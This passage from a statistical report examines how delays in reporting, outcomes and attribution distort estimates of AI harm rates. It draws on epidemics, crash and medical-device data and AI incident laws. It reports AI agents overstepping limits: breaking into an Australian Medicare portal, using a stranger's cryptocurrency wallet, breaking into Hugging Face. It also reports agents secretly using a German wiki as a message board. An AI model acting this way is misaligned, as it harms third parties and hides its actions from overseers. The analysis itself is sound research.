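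The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor whose software crawls the web for media reports and classifies them, according to Wei and Heim. Many of its entries concern events that have harmed nobody. The software labelled one entry, OECD's *AI Misalignment Leads to Harmful and Violent Outputs in Language Models* (2026), a hazard because the study behind it described a credible risk but no actual harm. An analyst has to remove such entries before computing an event rate, and an automatic classifier will mislabel some of them.

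Its dates are also a problem. OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) is dated 17 September and links to a CNET article published two days later. The entry is about a laboratory study, so its date can only be when the research was published or first reported. If an entry describes a real harm, using the date of first coverage as the event date would hide the whole reporting delay.

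Like the AIID, AIAAIC (the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository) is a voluntary database that filters public submissions. Its spreadsheet usually gives only the year of an incident. That is enough for a yearly count, but a harm that occurred in late December and reached the newspapers in January would appear to have taken a year to be reported.

None of these databases has a deadline, so their delays depend on when somebody tells a journalist and when an editor gets to the story. Updates also depend on news coverage, so if an injured victim dies six months later and no newspaper covers the death, the database will probably still list an injury.

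### Crashes and medical devices

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required certain companies to report crashes since 2021. Its current rules, in the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), were issued in April 2025, took effect on 16 June 2025 and last three years from the date of issue. They cover automated driving systems, which perform the entire driving task, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human driver pays attention. A crash falls under the rules if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

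For both kinds of system, the company has five calendar days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, set off an air bag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing, but only when the crash involved a vehicle with an automated driving system. Crashes of these vehicles that cause less serious damage go into a monthly report. Fines for late or incomplete reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

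The five-day reporting deadline runs from when the company receives "notice" of the crash, which NHTSA defines broadly. A news article, a customer complaint or a lawsuit counts, even if the company has not verified it. But if the first notice is a lawsuit that arrives a year after the crash, a report filed five days later is on time.

How soon a company learns of a crash depends largely on the data its vehicles send. Automated vehicles usually have many sensors and can send data to the company almost immediately. Level 2 cars generally belong to private owners, and some of these cars send little data. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer may not know of a crash unless the owner reports it, and that a company may report more crashes simply because it has better data.

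A single delay distribution for the whole industry could be misleading if companies report at different speeds. Suppose company A files 90% of its eventual crash reports within a month and company B files 30%. If they have equal numbers of crashes, 60% of all reports arrive within a month. If A grows until it accounts for 80% of the crashes, the figure rises to 78%, although neither company reports any faster. An analyst who still divides the latest month's report count by 60% would overestimate that month's crashes by 30%. Estimating delays separately for each company avoids this error, provided each has enough crashes for a reliable estimate.

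NHTSA's updating rule is useful for estimating a severity risk. When a company learns something materially new about one of the more serious crashes, including a change in the highest severity alleged, it must update the report by the 15th of the following month. However, the company doesn't have to look for such information. If a pedestrian dies in the hospital three weeks after a crash and nobody tells the company, the public record may always show an injury. In that case, waiting longer would not make the estimate more accurate.

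The public files are also less precise than the reports, because NHTSA removes the day from every date. A crash in March with a report in April could have been reported anywhere from one to 60 days later, so outsiders cannot check whether the company met the five-day deadline. The published submission date is that of the first version, even when a later version changes the severity. To estimate when the severity changed, an analyst would have to save each monthly file and compare it with the next.

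Changes in the reporting rules also make the data harder to compare over time. The original order required a first report within one day and a fuller one within ten. NHTSA (2021) then replaced these with a single report within five days for crashes that led only to a tow-away or an air bag deployment. The 2025 amendment extended the five-day limit to the most serious crashes, added a $1,000 damage threshold for some minor ones, and stopped most duplicate reports from different companies. It also ended routine updates when there was nothing new to report. A drop in reports after June 2025 could come from any of these changes, and reporting delays from before that date may not apply afterwards.

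California's DMV gave companies testing autonomous vehicles ten days from the collision to report it. Counting from the event makes delays much more predictable, but it is only reasonable when the company can be expected to know of the event immediately. A company testing its own cars usually does, but a chatbot's developer usually doesn't know that a user has followed the chatbot's advice and fallen ill.

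The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has the best set of dates. A manufacturer generally has 30 calendar days to report a death or serious injury after becoming aware of it, or five working days if the problem needs urgent action to protect the public. The public records can include the dates on which the event occurred, the manufacturer learned of it, and the FDA received the report. With all three, an analyst can separate the time the manufacturer took to learn of the harm from the time it took to report it.

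Many reports leave the event date blank. If recent events are more likely to lack a date, the missing dates produce the same bias as the undated swine flu cases in Canada. The reports also have no reliable label for AI, so the analyst has to match them with the FDA's separate list of AI-enabled devices. Even then, reports about the same machine can describe either a broken cable or a wrong diagnosis by the software.

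### Laws written for AI

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

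These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the high-risk rules. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to most high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as toys. The postponement covers the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 will apply to few systems before those dates.

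Since August 2025 the AI Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. Companies that sign it have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, counted from when they learn that their model was involved.

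The code also requires an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The update requirement is the most useful provision in the AI-specific rules for estimating harm rates. If companies comply, a regulator can tell to within about four weeks when a company learned that an injury had become permanent or a victim had died. Outside researchers can't do this, because the reports go to the authorities and not to the public.

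Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The narrow definition includes loss of control over a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), but only if these cause death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can count even if no one is hurt, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

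Each report must give the date of the incident, but the public will see only an anonymized yearly summary, beginning in 2027. If the summary contains only totals, outsiders cannot adjust them for reporting delay. New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Wei and Heim explain that China's rule makes providers of generative AI set up channels for user complaints and report illegal content to the government. A count of those reports would be a poor measure of injuries or financial losses.

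The woman in the earlier example, whose kidneys failed after a chatbot suggested too much ibuprofen, would probably not appear in most of these systems. Reporting systems for cars don't cover chatbots, and those for medical devices usually don't either. One kidney injury also falls far short of a catastrophe under California's law. The developer would have to report the case under the EU code if the model were capable enough, the code covered this kind of harm, and the company knew about it. Otherwise, the case would be recorded only if a newspaper reported it.

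### What companies publish voluntarily

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's law and the EU code. The law and the code left out much of what its models did. That summer, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) used a German wiki as a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident did not fit neatly into the code's categories of security breach or serious harm.

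*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI knew its agents had used the wiki but kept quiet for weeks. In a statement carried by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to misbehavior it had already described, and that there was no clear standard for reporting such episodes. Faster detection would not have shortened this delay, because OpenAI already knew about the episode.

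On 16 September OpenAI introduced a disclosure procedure that lets any employee flag a suspected case for review by the safety and alignment teams. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which often involve outside organizations, take longer and have no stated limit. Because harm to outsiders often makes a case complex, the most harmful cases may well have the longest delays. If so, an estimator that assumes the same delay for mild and severe events would be wrong.

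Other developers' incidents may become public only when the developer releases a new model. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents the company publishes with its models. If a developer saves up incidents for the next system card, the reporting delay depends on the release schedule. An incident a week before a launch might appear in a week, while one just after it might not appear for months. A smooth delay curve such as a gamma distribution would fit these data badly, so an analyst would do better to use the launch dates directly.

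### How late the reports are

The reporting delay has two parts, the time $A$ until the company discovers the event and the time $B$ from discovery to the report. Most legal deadlines limit only $B$. If every company files within $L$ days of discovery, then

$$P(A+B \le t) \ge P(A \le t-L).$$

When the deadline is 15 days after discovery, a regulator looking at events from 60 days ago should have reports of at least those that companies discovered within 45 days. The number of such events depends entirely on $A$, which the law does not specify. If companies discover half of their reportable events within 45 days, up to half could still be missing even though every company has obeyed the law.

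In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public files. The breach is unusually well documented because the government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives most of the dates below. The last is the date of a news report, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

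| Date in 2026 | What had happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed the agency responsible | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff found the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office knew | 92 |
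| 24 September | The breach was public | 97 |

A law requiring a report within 15 days of awareness would have made little difference. If OpenAI first learned of the breach on 12 August, it would have had until 27 August, 69 days after the event. It missed that hypothetical deadline by only two weeks. Most of the delay came earlier, when OpenAI had apparently not noticed what its agent had done. (It may have noticed somewhat before 12 August, since the documents show only that the security team had recorded the breach by then.)

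The agency's own delays were short by comparison. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours until a daily check. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. These delays still matter for estimation, because the reporting delay depends on which date the analyst chooses. It is 83 days if the data source is the agency's inbox and 97 days if it is the news.

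OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and it discovered many other cases months after they happened. By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). OpenAI added four of these that week. All four happened in June, but OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model used someone else's cryptocurrency wallet without permission on 26 June. OpenAI discovered this in September and published it in October, about 16 weeks after the event.

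Using these 19 cases as a normal delay distribution would be a mistake, because OpenAI went back through old records after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Such a search can reveal many old events at once, but it may not happen again. The concentration in May and June is hard to interpret. The agents may have misbehaved more in those months, or the reviewers may have searched them more thoroughly. OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, so later months may really have fewer events.

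The most recent case on the page happened on 6 October, and OpenAI had published it by 16 October. Right truncation would produce such a short delay even if OpenAI had not become faster at publishing, because slower October cases could not yet be on the page. To compare October with June fairly, an analyst would have to count only June incidents that became public within the same short time, or wait until October is as old as June was.

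The date of the oldest case is uncertain. Forlini gives January as the earliest month on the page. Fried and Sabin put the earliest incident in October, and describe models uploading files to public websites twice, in October and January. The accounts may differ because one dates the case by its first occurrence and the other by its last. The case was either about 11 months old or about eight when it was published on 16 September. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the company's first six reports as covering behavior it had observed in the previous six months, which suggests that OpenAI saw this case well after at least one of the uploads.

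Reports can also be late for older kinds of AI. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla because the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they occurred. The agency said its order at the time required most of these crashes to be reported within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Many of the reports arrived in a single batch. An analyst who downloaded the public data just before that batch would have had no sign that the earlier months were incomplete, and would have estimated Tesla's reporting delays from the crashes that the fault had not affected.

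## Harms whose outcome comes late or is never recorded

Analysts who have a dated record for each patient can estimate the outcome delay and the risk from the same data, without borrowing a delay from another outbreak. But most methods for doing this also need recorded recoveries, and AI incident databases almost never record that a harmful event led to nothing worse.

### Counting only finished cases

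The simplest of these methods ignores everyone who is still ill. If $D$ people have died and $R$ have recovered, the *resolved-case ratio* is

$$\frac{D}{D+R}.$$

Dividing deaths by the sum of deaths and recoveries needs only two totals, so an estimate is available very early. By 21 January 2020, four of the first hospital patients in Wuhan with the new coronavirus had died and 25 had recovered. *Real-time tentative assessment of the epidemiological characteristics of novel coronavirus infections* (2020) used these numbers to estimate a 14% risk of death in hospital, with an interval from 3.9% to 32%.

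The ratio is correct on average if deaths and recoveries take equally long. Otherwise, the faster outcome is overrepresented among the finished cases. Let $u_D$ be the share of eventual deaths that have already happened, and $u_R$ the same share for recoveries. With a true fatality risk $p$, the expected numbers so far satisfy

$$\frac{D}{R} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{u_D}{u_R}.$$

So the estimated odds of death are off by a factor of $u_D/u_R$. For COVID-19, *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* (Verity, Okell and colleagues, 2020) estimated that, on average, patients who died did so 17.8 days after their first symptoms and survivors left hospital 24.7 days after theirs. It put the epidemic's early growth at 14% a day. If every patient took exactly the average time, $u_D$ would be about 2.6 times $u_R$, and a true risk of 10% would look like 23%.

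Epiverse-TRACE simulated a larger difference, with deaths after five days on average and recoveries after 15. The true risk was 10%, but the resolved-case ratio gave 26.4%, with an interval from 17.6% to 37.0%. The interval doesn't include the true value because it allows only for chance.

Missing recoveries have the same effect as slow ones. Hospitals and governments have stronger reasons to report a death promptly than to report that a patient went home. Thomas and Marks mention resolved-case ratios above 30% for Italy, France and the United States in April 2020, and think late reporting of recoveries was probably responsible. If an agency reports every death but only one recovery in ten, a true risk of 5% appears as 34%. If it reports no recoveries, the ratio is 100% from the first death.

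### Following each patient

Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues (2005), in *Methods for Estimating the Case Fatality Ratio*, adapted the Kaplan-Meier method, a standard tool of medical statistics, to include patients who are still ill. The usual Kaplan-Meier method estimates how long people survive when researchers have followed some of them for longer than others. It computes the risk of death on each day among those still under observation, then multiplies the daily chances of survival together.

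Recovery complicates this because a patient who recovers can no longer die of the disease. An analyst who treats recovered patients as lost to follow-up assumes they still face the same risk of death as patients still in hospital. *Risk factors for in-hospital mortality in laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 patients in the Netherlands* explains that this makes the estimated risk of death too high.

Ghani and colleagues therefore track both outcomes. Suppose $n_j$ patients are still in hospital and under observation at the start of day $j$ after admission, and that $d_j$ of them die that day and $r_j$ recover. The chance of still being in hospital at the end of day $j$ is

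$$S_j = \prod_{k\le j}\left(1-\frac{d_k+r_k}{n_k}\right).$$

To die on day $j$, a patient has to be in hospital at the end of the previous day and then die. Adding up over all days gives the probability of having died, and a second sum gives the probability of having recovered:

$$\theta_D=\sum_j S_{j-1}\frac{d_j}{n_j}, \qquad \theta_R=\sum_j S_{j-1}\frac{r_j}{n_j}.$$

While some patients remain in hospital, the two probabilities add up to less than one. Ghani and colleagues assume that the remaining outcomes will divide in the same proportion as the earlier ones, which gives the estimate

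$$\hat p=\frac{\theta_D}{\theta_D+\theta_R}.$$

Suppose a faulty AI product puts 200 people in hospital, 100 of them three weeks ago and 100 one week ago. The calculation below uses weeks instead of days.

| Week after admission | Patients under observation | Deaths | Recoveries | Chance of still being in hospital at the start | Added to $\theta_D$ | Added to $\theta_R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
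| 1 | 200 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 80 | 4 | 36 | 0.8 | 4% | 36% |
| 3 | 40 | 2 | 28 | 0.4 | 2% | 28% |
| Total | | 26 | 84 | | 16% | 74% |

Only 80 patients appear in the second week because the 80 newer patients still in hospital have been there for just one week. The estimate is 16/90, or 17.8%. The naive ratio of 26/200, or 13%, is too low. The resolved-case ratio of 26/110, or 23.6%, is too high because the newer group has already had its early deaths but few of its recoveries, which mostly come later.

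The method also gives a range that needs no assumption about the remaining 10% of patients. The risk is 16% if all of them recover and 26% if all of them die. The point estimate of 17.8% could be wrong if the patients who stay longest have a different risk from the rest. In this example, very few of the late outcomes were deaths.

Ghani and colleagues compared this with a *parametric mixture model*, which describes the patients as a mixture of two groups. A share $p$ will die and the rest will recover, and each group has its own delay distribution, such as a gamma. Write $f_D$ and $f_R$ for the densities of the two delays, and $F_D$ and $F_R$ for the probabilities that the outcome comes within a given time. A patient contributes one of three terms to the likelihood:

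- $p\,f_D(t)$ for a death at time $t$,
- $(1-p)\,f_R(t)$ for a recovery at time $t$,
- $p\,[1-F_D(t)]+(1-p)\,[1-F_R(t)]$ for a patient still in hospital after time $t$.

The last term covers both possible outcomes for someone whose outcome is unknown. A computer finds the risk and the delay distributions that make the whole set of records most probable. The analyst can then extend the curves past the longest observed stay, but the result depends on their assumed shape.

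### The test on SARS in Hong Kong

Ghani and colleagues tested four estimators on the 2003 SARS epidemic in Hong Kong: the naive ratio, the resolved-case ratio, the modified Kaplan-Meier method and the mixture model. They excluded 149 of the 1,755 cases, mostly people who had caught the disease while in hospital for something else. Of the remaining 1,606, 14.2% eventually died, compared with 17.2% of the full set. They then reconstructed what an analyst would have known at seven dates from 2 April onward, because before then there were too few deaths and recoveries to estimate anything. In the first week of April, 86% of outcomes were still unknown.

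The public totals are enough to track the two simple ratios. The first row below uses the Hong Kong figures in WHO's *Cumulative Number of Reported Probable Cases of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome (SARS)* (2003), and the other rows use WHO's updates of 21 and 29 April.

| Date in 2003 | Cases | Deaths | Recoveries | Outcomes known | Naive ratio | Resolved-case ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
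| 12 April | 1,108 | 35 | 215 | 23% | 3.2% | 14.0% |
| 21 April | 1,402 | 94 | 436 | 38% | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 29 April | 1,572 | 150 | 759 | 58% | 9.5% | 16.5% |

The resolved-case ratio was already close to the final 17.2% when fewer than half of the outcomes were known. The naive ratio took much longer to get close, rising from 15.8% on 25 May to 17.0% on 30 June, according to Yip, Lau and colleagues in *A Chain Multinomial Model for Estimating the Real-Time Fatality Rate*. Some people concluded from this steady rise that the virus was becoming deadlier.

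The more elaborate methods did not clearly do better. The Kaplan-Meier estimates were too low early in April, and the confidence interval for 9 April excluded the eventual value. They became reasonable from 30 April, when fewer than 40% of outcomes were unknown. The mixture model gave reasonable estimates until 30 April and then drifted too high, because the gamma distribution fitted the later data badly. Lognormal and Weibull distributions fitted no better. The resolved-case ratio did badly only on 16 April, when its estimate was too low and the interval excluded the eventual value.

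Ghani and colleagues nevertheless preferred the Kaplan-Meier method overall, partly because it uses data on patients who are still ill and so should reflect a change in the risk sooner. But Thomas and Marks put the earliest estimates from the Kaplan-Meier and mixture methods at around 7–8%, further from the true value than the simple ratio on the same dates.

Conditions favored the simple ratio, though, because patients who died and patients who recovered both spent an average of 23 days in hospital. Ghani and colleagues point out that guidelines partly decided when survivors could leave, so the equal stays were not due to the disease alone. The ratio was less reliable in Canada, where 10 patients had died and 26 had recovered by 12 April. That gives 28%, while the final figure in WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015) is 17%. With only 36 finished cases, the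 95% interval runs from about 14% to 45%, so chance alone could explain the difference.

The choice of method can change the estimate substantially. In a separate analysis of 1,425 Hong Kong cases reported by 28 April, *Epidemiological determinants of spread of causal agent of severe acute respiratory syndrome* (2003) estimated the fatality risk for patients under 60 as 13.2% (9.8% to 16.8%) with gamma distributions and 6.8% (4.0% to 9.6%) with a non-parametric method. These intervals do not overlap. For older patients, the estimates were 43.3% and 55.0%, respectively. Each interval leaves out the uncertainty about which method to use.

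When more than 60% of outcomes are unknown, Ghani and colleagues recommend giving the range from $\theta_D$ to $1-\theta_R$ instead of a single estimate. In Hong Kong, this range always contained the eventual value but stayed wide until very late in the epidemic. This advice seems right for AI harms too, although the range may be very wide.

### When no one records a recovery

Suppose a database lists 100 harmful events, all six months old. Five have led to a severe outcome, and nobody has recorded what happened in the other 95. Then $\theta_D$ is 5% and $\theta_R$ is zero, so the range runs from 5% to 100%. The point estimate and the resolved-case ratio are both 100%.

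An analyst might reasonably reject 100% and look for something more plausible. But two very different explanations fit the data equally well. The severity risk may be 5%, with every severe outcome already in. Or it may be 10%, with half of the severe outcomes still to come. In both cases the expected number so far is

$$100 \times 0.05 \times 1 = 100 \times 0.10 \times 0.5 = 5.$$

The dates of the five outcomes cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose a share $F(t)$ of severe outcomes comes within $t$ months under the first explanation. Under the second, suppose the share is $F(t)/2$ for the first six months and the rest come later. The second explanation has twice the risk, so the risk multiplied by the share is the same on every day of the six months, and both explanations predict the same data. More events of the same age would make the 5% more precise but would not help tell the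 explanations apart.

A longer follow-up would help. If the severity risk is 10% and the other half of the severe outcomes occur in the next six months, the analyst should see about five more, and the chance of seeing none is below 1%. Six more months without a severe outcome would therefore rule out this version of the 10% explanation, but not a version in which the remaining outcomes take three years. Without recorded recoveries, the follow-up has to be longer than the longest delay, and for a new kind of harm nobody knows how long that is.

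Even with recoveries, the longest delays are hard to estimate. In *Nonparametric Estimation of the Case Fatality Ratio with Competing Risks Data*, Jewell, Lei and colleagues (2005) explain that few patients remain under observation at the longest times, so the end of the curve is very uncertain. They consider stopping the calculation earlier, which may miss some late deaths but can reduce the total error.

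Another option is to assume the delay to death is already known. *Real-Time Estimation of the Case Fatality Ratio and Risk Factors of Death* (Nishiura, 2017) describes a mixture model that uses no recovery dates. A patient who has survived for a time $t$ contributes $1-p\,F_D(t)$ to the likelihood, whether that patient has recovered or is still ill. Here $p$ is the probability of death, and $F_D(t)$ is the probability that a patient who will die does so by time $t$. For South Korea's 2015 outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), the paper took the delay, which averaged 13.2 days, from the first ten reported patients who died. The model separated the risks of different groups using only 185 cases and 36 deaths.

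Medical data could be used to estimate the delay for AI harms that resemble harms doctors already understand. Kidney damage from too much ibuprofen probably takes just as long to become permanent when a chatbot recommended the dose, so researchers could estimate the delay from hospital data on other overdoses. There is no obvious source of such data for people who become isolated or delusional over months of conversation with a chatbot.

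Researchers can sometimes estimate missing recoveries, as Verity and colleagues did for COVID-19 cases outside mainland China, using the delay distribution and each country's published totals. AI incident databases have no such totals to draw on. The closest equivalent is the EU code's final report on a resolved incident, but a company can resolve an incident by fixing its model while a victim is still in hospital.

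A more useful entry would give the victim's condition on a stated date, such as "no further harm after 90 days". Regulators would not need this for every case, because following up a random sample would still tell them far more than no follow-up. For example, if they followed up a random 100 of 2,000 mild incidents and found two severe outcomes, they could estimate that about 40 of the 2,000 had become severe, with a wide interval of roughly 5 to 140.

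If regulators did collect such entries, they could also use a daily estimator that Yip and colleagues developed for SARS. It divides the day's risk of death among hospital patients by the combined risk of death and recovery, after smoothing both over neighboring days. It needs only daily counts of open cases, deaths and recoveries. In Hong Kong, its estimate stayed between 15% and 25% from early April to mid-June, while the naive ratio kept rising. But it too works well only when death and recovery take about equally long.

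### Harm first, attribution later

After a death involving AI, months may pass before anyone connects the death to the AI. This *attribution delay* comes after the outcome delay, and a severe outcome appears in the data as AI harm only when both have ended. Hospital deaths from SARS mostly had no attribution delay, because doctors already suspected SARS when the patient died.

Car crashes are the easiest case. A crash has a definite date, and doctors generally know within days or weeks whether an injured person will survive, although some disabilities take longer to assess. Police and the company can usually tell from the vehicle's records whether an automated system was on. An analyst who waits a few months should therefore be able to learn most outcomes, provided someone has checked on the victims.

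Suicides after chatbot use can be attributed to the chatbot months after the death. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died on 28 February 2024. His mother sued Character Technologies, whose chatbot he had used, on 22 October, 237 days later. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, 137 days later. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died on 8 November 2023, and her family sued Character Technologies in September 2025, about 22 months later.

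Peralta was the first of the three to die and the last whose family sued. A graph of lawsuits by filing date would put these deaths in the wrong order and show a rise in 2025 that partly reflects deaths from earlier years. Publicity about one lawsuit may also lead other families to look again at older deaths, so several old cases can surface together.

Three well-known cases are too few to estimate a delay distribution, and lawyers and journalists did not choose them at random. The filing date is also only one possible end point for the delay. Raine's parents found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone soon after he died, so they made the connection months before the public could. A lawsuit is an allegation, and a court may take years to decide whether the chatbot contributed to the death. A settlement can leave the question open permanently.

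Many US states give families about two years to sue over a wrongful death, with exceptions. This roughly caps the delay between a death and a lawsuit, so few new suits should appear long after that. But a death that nobody has connected to a chatbot by then may never enter the data.

Correcting only for the outcome delay can leave most of the error. Suppose a developer logs every conversation in which its chatbot encouraged self-harm, and 5% of these lead to a death one month later. Linking each death to the chatbot takes another 12 months. If such conversations double every eight months, the naive ratio of linked deaths to logged conversations is 1.6%. Adjusting for the one-month outcome delay raises it to 1.8%, while adjusting for the full 13-month delay gives the correct 5%.

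### What a recall date measures

Medical devices have better records of timing, but the best-studied date is when a device was recalled, not when any harm occurred. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI-enabled devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices, and 43.4% of these recalls came within a year of clearance.

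The crude share of devices with a recall is 60/950, or 6.3%. But many of the devices were new, so Lee and colleagues also used the ordinary Kaplan-Meier method, treating devices without a recall as censored. By this estimate, 3.4% of devices have a recall within one year of clearance, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. The five-year figure is about a third higher than the crude share. It covers only the first five years, so it doesn't require deciding whether devices without a recall by then have a low risk or a long delay.

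*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reports that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled by the end of August 2024, after a median of 1.2 years. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 458 days, but for the same 43 devices, so it is not independent confirmation. Truncation probably makes the median too short for all devices that will ever be recalled, because many of the 903 were authorized only recently.

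Using 458 days as the outcome delay in a severity estimate would be a mistake anyway. Suppose a hospital starts using a device two years after clearance. In month 26 after clearance the software misses a tumor, in month 32 doctors find that the cancer has spread, and in month 38 the manufacturer recalls the device. The outcome delay is six months, and the attribution delay is at most another six. The time from clearance to recall is 38 months, but 26 of those months passed before the software missed the tumor.

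Recalls and injuries may also occur without each other. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database for problem reports about each device and looked for safety notices from 18 European countries. They found neither for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The search relied on device and manufacturer names, so it may have missed some reports. Still, an analyst who used recalls as the final outcomes of reported harms would have no report or notice to link to about half of the recalls.

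### Fixed follow-up windows

Many of these difficulties disappear if the analyst asks a narrower question, such as how many harmful events lead to a death within 30 days. NHTSA's census of fatal US crashes uses this limit. The analyst includes only events at least 30 days old and ignores deaths after day 30. If 400 of 500 events are old enough and 12 of those led to a death within 30 days, the 30-day risk is 3%. The analyst does not have to estimate a delay distribution, and waiting longer does not change the definition.

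Even with a 30-day window, someone has to find out whether each victim was alive on day 30, and attributing a death can take far longer than the window. For chatbots, an analyst might count only deaths within 30 days of a harmful conversation, but have to wait two years to learn which deaths qualify. The analyst should state both periods, for example "deaths within 30 days, as known after two years".

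Products can also be ranked wrongly if the window is short. Suppose 4% of harmful events with product A lead to a severe outcome within 30 days and another 1% do so later, while for product B the figures are 2% and 8%. B looks half as dangerous as A on the 30-day measure, although its total risk of a severe outcome is twice as high (10% against 5%). A change that only postponed severe outcomes from day 25 to day 35 would look like a safety improvement.

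A 30-day follow-up is sensible for crash deaths, but even a year is short for device recalls. Lee and colleagues estimate that only about 41% of devices recalled within five years have a recall in the first year. Publishing the risk at several times, such as 30 days, one year and five years, would show whether severe outcomes are still accumulating. The five-year figure should stay blank for a product launched last year.

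## Estimating reporting delays and filling in recent counts

A regulator who wants to know whether harm rose last month cannot wait a year for the late reports. A nowcast estimates last month's total by dividing the current count by the share of reports that has probably arrived. Analysts have to estimate that share from past delays, but the delays they have been able to observe are disproportionately short.

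### Why observed delays are too short

Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, explain the problem using COVID-19 deaths up to 5 April 2020. Someone who fell ill on 20 March appears in these data only if they died within 16 days, and someone who fell ill on 31 March only if they died within five. The average time to death therefore looks shorter for people who fell ill later, even if the true average is the same.

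Growth in the number of harms makes this worse. Suppose half of all AI harms reach a database immediately and half after six months, so the true mean delay is three months. If the number of harms is steady, fast and slow reports eventually arrive in equal numbers. But if harms double every three months, the slow reports arriving today are about harms from six months ago, when there were a quarter as many. Fast reports then make up 80% of arrivals, and the mean delay appears to be 1.2 months.

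With a steady number of harms, the error fades as the record gets longer. With steady growth it never does. If delays follow a gamma distribution with mean $T$ and coefficient of variation $v$, and events have been growing at a rate $r$ for much longer than the typical delay, then

$$\text{observed mean delay} = \frac{T}{1+rTv^2}.$$

If an AI product's harmful events double every eight months and the true mean reporting delay is six months, the observed mean delay is 3.9 months when $v=1$ and 1.9 months when $v=2$. If every report took exactly six months, the observed mean would be correct. More uneven delays therefore increase the error in the observed mean delay, even though they reduce the error in the naive fatality ratio, as the earlier table for steady growth showed.

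The delays that Russell and colleagues used for the Diamond Princess show how large the effect can be. They came from *Incubation Period and Other Epidemiological Characteristics of 2019 Novel Coronavirus Infections* (Linton, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2020), which had dates for 39 patients who had been admitted to hospital and died by the end of January 2020. The mean time from admission to death was 8.6 days without a correction for truncation and 13.0 days with one (interval 8.7 to 20.9). The correction changed the longest delays most, raising the cutoff for the slowest 5% of deaths from 20.5 to 33.1 days.

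Russell and colleagues used the 13-day delay for their main fatality estimates and the 8.6-day delay as a check. In an outbreak growing by 14% a day, using the longer delay instead of the shorter one would raise the delay-adjusted fatality risk by about 28%.

Among patients not known to have died, Linton and colleagues found a much larger change in the mean time from first symptoms to hospital admission, which rose from 3.9 to 9.7 days. The standard deviation of those delays was more than twice the mean. Among patients who died, whose delays varied much less, the mean rose only from 6.2 to 6.6 days.

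### Allowing for reports that could not have arrived yet

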